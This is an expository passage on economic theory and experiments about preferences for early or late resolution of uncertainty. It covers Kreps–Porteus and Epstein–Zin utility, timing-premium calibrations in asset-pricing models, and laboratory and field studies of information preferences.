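If consistent planning outside expected utility requires caring about when uncertainty is resolved, that is a small drawback for anyone who already cares. Duffie and Epstein, on introspection, find such concern "at least reasonable, if not compelling". Anxiety seems an obvious source of it, since a person who dreads bad news may want the wait to be over.

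Epstein (2008) argues in *Living with Risk* that accounting for anxiety means departing from the Kreps–Porteus model. Suppose someone values a gamble at a sure 103 if it resolves at once, and each month of dread lowers that value by 2. With two months to wait, the gamble is worth 99 to her and she prefers a sure 100, but with one month to wait, it is worth 101 and she prefers to gamble. If she can delay her choice for a month, she foresees that she will gamble, which she now considers a mistake, so she would pay up to 1 unit now to commit to the sure 100. In Epstein's own example, which concerns hope, a lottery ticket is worth choosing months before the draw, for the pleasure of the wait, but not shortly before it.

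A Kreps–Porteus agent gains nothing from commitment, because she values a menu as much as its best option. She can refuse the gamble when it is two months away and accept a similar one that is one month away, but then she must expect to refuse, a month from now, the kind of one-month gamble she accepts today. Epstein considers this expectation unnatural in many settings. Dread that builds up over the wait does not fit recursive utility, in which today's dread of a gamble can depend only on how much she will value the gamble tomorrow.

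Epstein does not call the anxious person irrational. In *Living with Risk*, both the length of the wait and the average payoff are part of what she chooses, and her ranking changes because the remaining wait has changed. The objection also does not apply to other reasons for wanting early resolution, such as planning, and Kreps and Porteus did not commit to any one reason. It does mean that an observer cannot identify anxiety from choices among trees alone, and would also have to see whether people pay to restrict their later options.

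Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, had already asked whether an anxious person who prefers more information is likely to be dynamically consistent. According to Epstein, they stress that inconsistency arises naturally where anticipation matters, and they recommend modelling the demand for information without assuming consistency. The same work gives exact conditions under which a consistent agent always prefers more information, so consistency and this preference are compatible, though the combination need not be common. Their doubt and Epstein's argument make anxiety a poor defence of recursive utility, and a better defence is that it keeps plans consistent.

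### Pope's patient

Pope and Selten appeal to hope in objecting to independence. They also argue that the weights in a mixture cannot be probabilities, because a coin that chooses between two gambles would have to land before either gamble is resolved. But in the 1978 model, several coins can land on the same date. Chew and Epstein derive the model's form without assuming independence. They assume consistency, and that the premium for early resolution, measured in probabilities, depends on no feature of the possible futures except how good they are.

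Pope and Selten's medical example is more troubling. A patient has a 45% chance of going blind in 50 months, a 45% chance of losing all sense of balance, and a 10% chance of neither. He will learn which after 46 months. A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise the chance of blindness to 90%. He would slightly prefer a 90% chance of losing his balance to a 90% chance of blindness, but no treatment offers that. His untreated odds are a 50–50 mixture of the two 90% gambles, so independence requires him to refuse the treatment. Pope and Selten think he might reasonably accept it, because he could learn Braille in the meantime and would not spend four years wondering which loss to expect.

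Learning Braille is a matter of planning. Once the tree includes the decision to learn it, the axioms allow him to accept the treatment, just as they allow a saver's ranking of income gambles to violate independence. His wondering is harder to account for, because it makes the mixture worse for him than either of its parts, which the model rules out.

Chew and Epstein's theorems show that if preferences are continuous and consistent and respect a mild form of "more is better", an agent who does not mind when she learns which of two equally good futures awaits her cannot rank a mixture of them below both. A consistent patient who does rank mixtures this way must therefore care when he learns which of two equally bad losses is coming. Such concern is much easier to understand in someone who may have to prepare for blindness than in a student waiting to hear from two equally attractive schools.

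## How strong the preference is: calibrations and experiments, 2004 to 2026

Economists who use Epstein–Zin utility choose RRA and the EIS to fit evidence on risk-taking, saving and asset prices. The same two numbers determine how much the agent would pay to have risk resolve early. For years, finance researchers gave little attention to the size of that payment, although their best-known model depends on the agent wanting early resolution.

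### Shares and slow-moving growth

Shares have historically returned far more than safe assets. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that the standard model could not explain the gap with an RRA of 10 or less, which they took as the limit of the plausible. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron offered an explanation in 2004, the long-run risk model. As Epstein and colleagues set it out, monthly consumption growth has an ordinary random part and an expected part, x, that drifts slowly:

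growth next month = m + x + σ · (random shock)

x next month = a · x + kσ · (another random shock).

With a = 0.979, a change in x takes almost three years to fade by half. With k = 0.044, the monthly shocks to x are tiny, but they last so long that a typical one eventually changes the level of consumption by about 1.6%, twice as much as a typical ordinary shock. An expected-utility agent demands no extra return for bearing news about x, because the news doesn't change her current consumption. An Epstein–Zin agent whose RRA exceeds 1/EIS dislikes bad news about x as soon as she hears it, because it lowers her future utility. Shares lose value on the same bad news, so she holds them only if their average return is high. Bansal and Yaron also need an EIS above 1, since a lower one would make the safe interest rate too high or too volatile.

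### The price of knowing next month

Epstein and colleagues turn this agent's preference into a thought experiment. Her consumption follows the process above, and she learns it month by month. She may instead learn all of it next month, if she gives up a fixed fraction of what she consumes now and at every later date. The largest fraction she would accept is the timing premium,

π* = 1 − U/U*,

where U is her utility when risk resolves gradually and U* her utility when it all resolves next month. When the EIS is 1 and σ is constant, the premium has a closed form:

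π* = 1 − exp[ (α/2) · β²σ²/(1 − β²) · (1 + k²β²/(1 − βa)²) ].

In the last bracket, the 1 stands for ordinary shocks and the other term for shocks to x. The middle fraction comes from discounting. A lasting shock that arrives n months after next month has weight βⁿ in next month's log utility. If all risk resolves next month, the agent faces one large gamble whose variance contains the squares of those weights, and those squares sum to 1/(1 − β²). If risk resolves gradually, she subtracts a penalty for each shock in the month it arrives and discounts that penalty by βⁿ, so the weights sum to 1/(1 − β), which is almost twice as much when β is close to 1.

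Bansal and Yaron's monthly figures are β = 0.998 and σ = 0.0078. For an RRA of 10, α is −9, so the first factor is −4.5. The second factor is about 0.0152 and the term in brackets is about 4.66. Multiplying the three gives an exponent of −0.318, which means the agent would permanently give up 27% of her consumption. If x were constant, the term in brackets would be 1 and the premium would be a little under 7%.

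Other values of the EIS require numerical solutions. The table gives some of the premiums that Epstein and colleagues computed.

| Consumption growth | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 10 | 1 | 27% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
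| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent changes in probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The disaster models come from Robert Barro (2009) and Jessica Wachter (2013). In Barro's model, consumption has a 1.7% chance each year of falling suddenly, by 29% on average. In Wachter's, the chance of disaster rises and falls slowly. When Epstein and colleagues hold that chance constant in her model, the premium drops from 42% to 22%, so persistence raises the premium here too.

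They also compare the premium with what the agent would pay to eliminate all risk, which is 48% of consumption in the 27% case. They attribute between two-thirds and three-quarters of the welfare loss from risk to late resolution. That looks too high, because the ratio they use would be well above zero even for an agent who did not care about timing. In the closed form, the penalty for risk in log utility is 0.636 with gradual resolution and 0.319 with early resolution, so late resolution accounts for about half of the penalty.

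Setting the EIS close to 1/RRA would shrink the premium, but with a high RRA the EIS would be well below 1, and the model would fit interest rates poorly. Barro's model would then also imply, contrary to the evidence, that greater uncertainty raises share prices relative to dividends. Replacing expected utility with disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent, doesn't help either. The exponent behind the premium becomes about twice or about 30 times as large, depending on how one matches the two kinds of risk aversion.

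### Is 30% too much?

Epstein and colleagues use introspection to argue that the premium is too high. They ask, "why should I give up 25 percent… just to know earlier", when the knowledge is of no use. Economists already judge values of risk aversion this way, by asking what someone would pay to avoid a hypothetical gamble. The artificial set-up may even help, because if the agent could act on the news, the reader would also have to consider her saving, investments and attitude to risk.

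They concede that introspection is "at best a matter of opinion". Nobody has been offered such a trade, and the agent in the model lives for ever and stands in for a whole economy. It is also hard to imagine knowing one's future consumption without imagining some use for the knowledge, or some relief from anxiety, which recursive utility cannot represent. But both mistakes would raise a reader's answer, so someone who makes them and still finds 30% absurd has even more reason to doubt the calibration.

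One can accept that judgement and keep the model. Epstein has always regarded a timing premium as a drawback of separating RRA from the EIS, and a modeller may think the separation is worth having anyway. That position is easier to defend if the premium is 5% than if it is 30%, and in 2014 nobody had measured the premium directly.

### Paying in video time

In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) measured these preferences in 61 participants in Berlin. They used consumption in the laboratory because payments in money would have tested attitudes to income risk. At each of two 90-minute sessions, participants divided 180 half-minute units between watching YouTube and a dull task, moving sliders on a screen to a set value. Participants could not browse the rest of the internet, where knowing their timetable in advance might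 have been useful.

Participants made their choices a week before the first of these sessions and five weeks before the second. In the price list for timing, the early option gave 100 units of video at the first session and either 170 or 10 at the second, depending on a coin that the participant flipped immediately. The late option offered the same two amounts at the second session, but the coin was flipped five weeks later. Its amount for the first session rose from 30 units to 170 over 14 choices. Someone who chose the early option when the late one offered 110 units at the first session, but not when it offered 120, gave up about 15 units out of an expected 190, a premium of 7.9%.

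The mean premium was 4.52% and the median was zero. About 59% of participants had a premium below 2%, and about 15% had one above 10%, including two who would give up more than a third of their video time. Nobody had a strong preference for late resolution.

Meissner and Pfeiffer contrast their mean with the premiums above 20% in asset-pricing models. The two are not directly comparable, because the Epstein–Zin formula implies different premiums for different risks. For this coin, with an EIS of 1.5 and equal weight on the two sessions, it gives 21% at an RRA of 2, 10% at an RRA of 5 and 4% at an RRA of 10. A very risk-averse agent values either option almost entirely by its bad result, so she gains little from an early flip. The mean of 4.5% is therefore about what the usual finance parameters imply for this coin, though the median of zero is harder to reconcile with them.

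The experiment also tested the formula person by person. It estimated each participant's α, ρ and β from three further price lists, none of which varied the timing, and used these estimates to predict that person's premium. If the formula held, measured premiums would rise one for one with predicted premiums. The estimated slope was −0.18, significantly different from one but not from zero (p = 0.164). This is weak evidence against the formula, because there were only 61 participants, estimates from a few choices are noisy, and noise in the predictions would by itself pull the slope towards zero. For the group as a whole, the estimates of α and ρ were both 0.708. When the two are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility, and timing should not matter.

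*I Want to Know it Now* (2016), a preliminary draft, put the mean premium at about 4%. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), puts it at around 5% and finds a negative correlation between predicted and measured premiums. Kubler and colleagues report that roughly 40% of participants in the published version were indifferent to timing. Ordinary noise does not turn a positive relation into a negative one, so the published result is stronger evidence against Epstein–Zin utility. It is weaker evidence against the 1978 axioms, which allow people to differ in the shape of U and do not tie that shape to two exponents.

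### Has the coin already landed?

The 1978 model does not distinguish between a coin that will be flipped next week and one that has already been flipped but will stay covered until next week. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) found that participants preferred later resolution when the choice was framed as a compound lottery, with the outcome still to be determined, but earlier resolution when the outcome already existed and the choice was about information. They were willing to pay for their preference in both cases, so a single Kreps–Porteus utility cannot fit both.

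This pattern may not be general, but if it is, it is awkward for long-run risk models, because the shocks to future growth have not happened yet. Meissner and Pfeiffer's coin had also not yet been flipped, and their participants leaned towards flipping it early. *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 experiment by Zimmermann in which the sum of three dice decided whether people won. In that experiment, 45% wanted all the dice rolled on the first day, 24% wanted them all rolled on the third, and the rest wanted one rolled each day.

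### Boxes and clues

Gul and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the axioms directly. Each of 125 students at the University of Maryland picked one of three boxes on a screen. In one problem, one box held $10, and in another, two boxes did. The boxes opened a minute apart, and the student chose whether her own would open first or last.

Suppose one box holds the prize. If the student's own box opens first, she learns at once whether she has won. If it opens last, her chance of winning first goes from 1/3 to either zero or 1/2, and then the outcome is revealed. Most students preferred this gradual route. With two winning boxes, the gradual route takes her chance from 2/3 to either certainty or 1/2, and students were more inclined to choose immediate disclosure.

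A Kreps–Porteus agent must choose the same way in both problems. Let g(p) be the value she puts, when news arrives, on a chance p of winning, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1:

one prize: 1/3 at once, against (2/3) · g(1/2) gradually

two prizes: 2/3 at once, against 1/3 + (2/3) · g(1/2) gradually.

In both problems, the participant has a two-thirds chance of reaching an even gamble, which she can resolve now or a minute later. The remaining third is a sure loss in one problem and a sure win in the other. This part is the same whichever she chooses, so independence implies that it should not affect her choice. In both problems, she should prefer to know at once if and only if g(1/2) is below 1/2. The sure outcome evidently did affect choices, much as Pope and Selten's appeal to hope would suggest. Gul and colleagues explain the choices with a utility that gives extra weight to the best and worst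 moments along the way. The stakes were small, but the conflict with the model does not depend on risk aversion or the curvature of g.

The model is more consistent with the results of Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*. In their laboratory experiments, 1,182 participants chose between clues about whether they had already won $10. In the main design, they had an even chance of winning and waited about half an hour after the clue for the result. A positively skewed clue rarely brings good news, but the good news is conclusive. For example, half of all winners might be told that they have won, and everyone else told nothing, which leaves the others with a 1/3 chance of having won. With the corresponding negatively skewed clue, half of all losers are told that they have lost, and the others have a 2/3 chance of having won. Participants generally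 preferred positively skewed clues, and on average valued them even above full information.

With the same g, the agent prefers the positively skewed clue when g(2/3) − g(1/3) is less than 1/3. Both a convex curve such as p³ and a concave one such as √p satisfy this, so she can prefer positive skewness whether she likes or dislikes information. She prefers the skewed clue to full news when g(1/3) is greater than 1/3. If she also prefers it to no news, g must be convex over some range and concave over another, which the axioms permit.

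In five studies, 11% to 30% of participants avoided the most informative signals. Two were field studies, with 1,226 participants, on the genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and scores on an intelligence test. A significant minority of the avoiders would accept a positively skewed signal, so Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that tests that give such signals might reach people who refuse a full answer. It is uncertain how far these attitudes extend to consumption, since news about one's health or intelligence hurts in ways that news about next year's spending may not.

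### A bus depot and the options market

Evidence from outside the laboratory depends more heavily on modelling. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) reanalyse a well-known record of one manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. Replacing an engine costs money now and resolves some of the uncertainty about failure sooner than keeping it would. They fit a variant of Epstein–Zin utility with exponential functions, which can handle months with a loss, and their estimates suggest that the manager preferred late resolution.

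The estimate is fragile. The manager's parameter for risk is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.51, and his parameter for substitution over time is 0.56. The test rejects equality of the two only at the 10% level (p = 0.097). The payoffs are also a bus company's revenues and costs. The manager never chose between an early and a late version of the same risk, so his attitude to timing is inferred from the shape of the fitted functions.

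Asset prices, by contrast, support a preference for early resolution. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* derives a test of this preference from the returns that investors earn while they learn how informative a coming economic announcement will be. Its evidence comes from the volatility implied by options on the S&P 500 share index before the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements. This evidence indicates the direction of investors' preference but not its size, so it can't establish a timing premium of 30%.

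### Paying to remove persistence

Stanca calculates the share of consumption the long-run risk agent would give up to make growth shocks fade at once (a = 0), which he calls the persistence premium. At an EIS of 1, it is 30% if her RRA is 7.5 and about 40% if it is 10. In his analysis, she demands a high return on shares because persistence gives good months less chance to make up for bad ones, while her liking for the information that persistence brings lowers the return she demands.

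Calibrations can be compared with an experiment by Rohde and Yu (2024), which measured how much less people value a payoff that stays high or low over time than one redrawn at each date. Stanca finds that Epstein–Zin utility matches their result with an RRA of about 1.2 if the EIS is 1.5, and about 1 if the EIS is 1. With an RRA of 1.2 and an EIS of 1, the long-run risk formulas give a timing premium of 0.7% and a persistence premium of 1.1%. The preferences that fit the experiment are therefore very different from those that fit share prices.

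Rohde and Yu also found that dislike of persistence did not depend on a preference for information, whereas in Epstein–Zin utility a higher RRA strengthens both. Stanca's response is a more flexible φ, the function that governs risk in his version of the 1978 model:

φ(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (x/(1 − γ) + b)^γ, with b at least zero.

Its absolute risk aversion is A(x) = 1/(x/(1 − γ) + b), and Epstein–Zin utility is the case b = 0. Without discounting, the agent's preference for early resolution depends on how fast A falls as x rises. Suppose two agents both have A = 0.2 at x = 10, one with b = 0 and γ = −1, the other with b = 4 and γ = −9. At x = 15, A has fallen to 0.133 for the first agent but only to 0.182 for the second. The two are equally averse to small risks at x = 10, but the second agent's preference for early resolution is about a quarter as strong.

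According to Stanca, this family can reproduce the dislike of persistence in Rohde and Yu's experiment with much less risk aversion than finance usually assumes, and with a weaker preference for information. The separation is only partial, however, because A never rises with x, so every agent in the family at least weakly prefers early resolution. The family therefore cannot describe Nielsen's participants who paid to wait.
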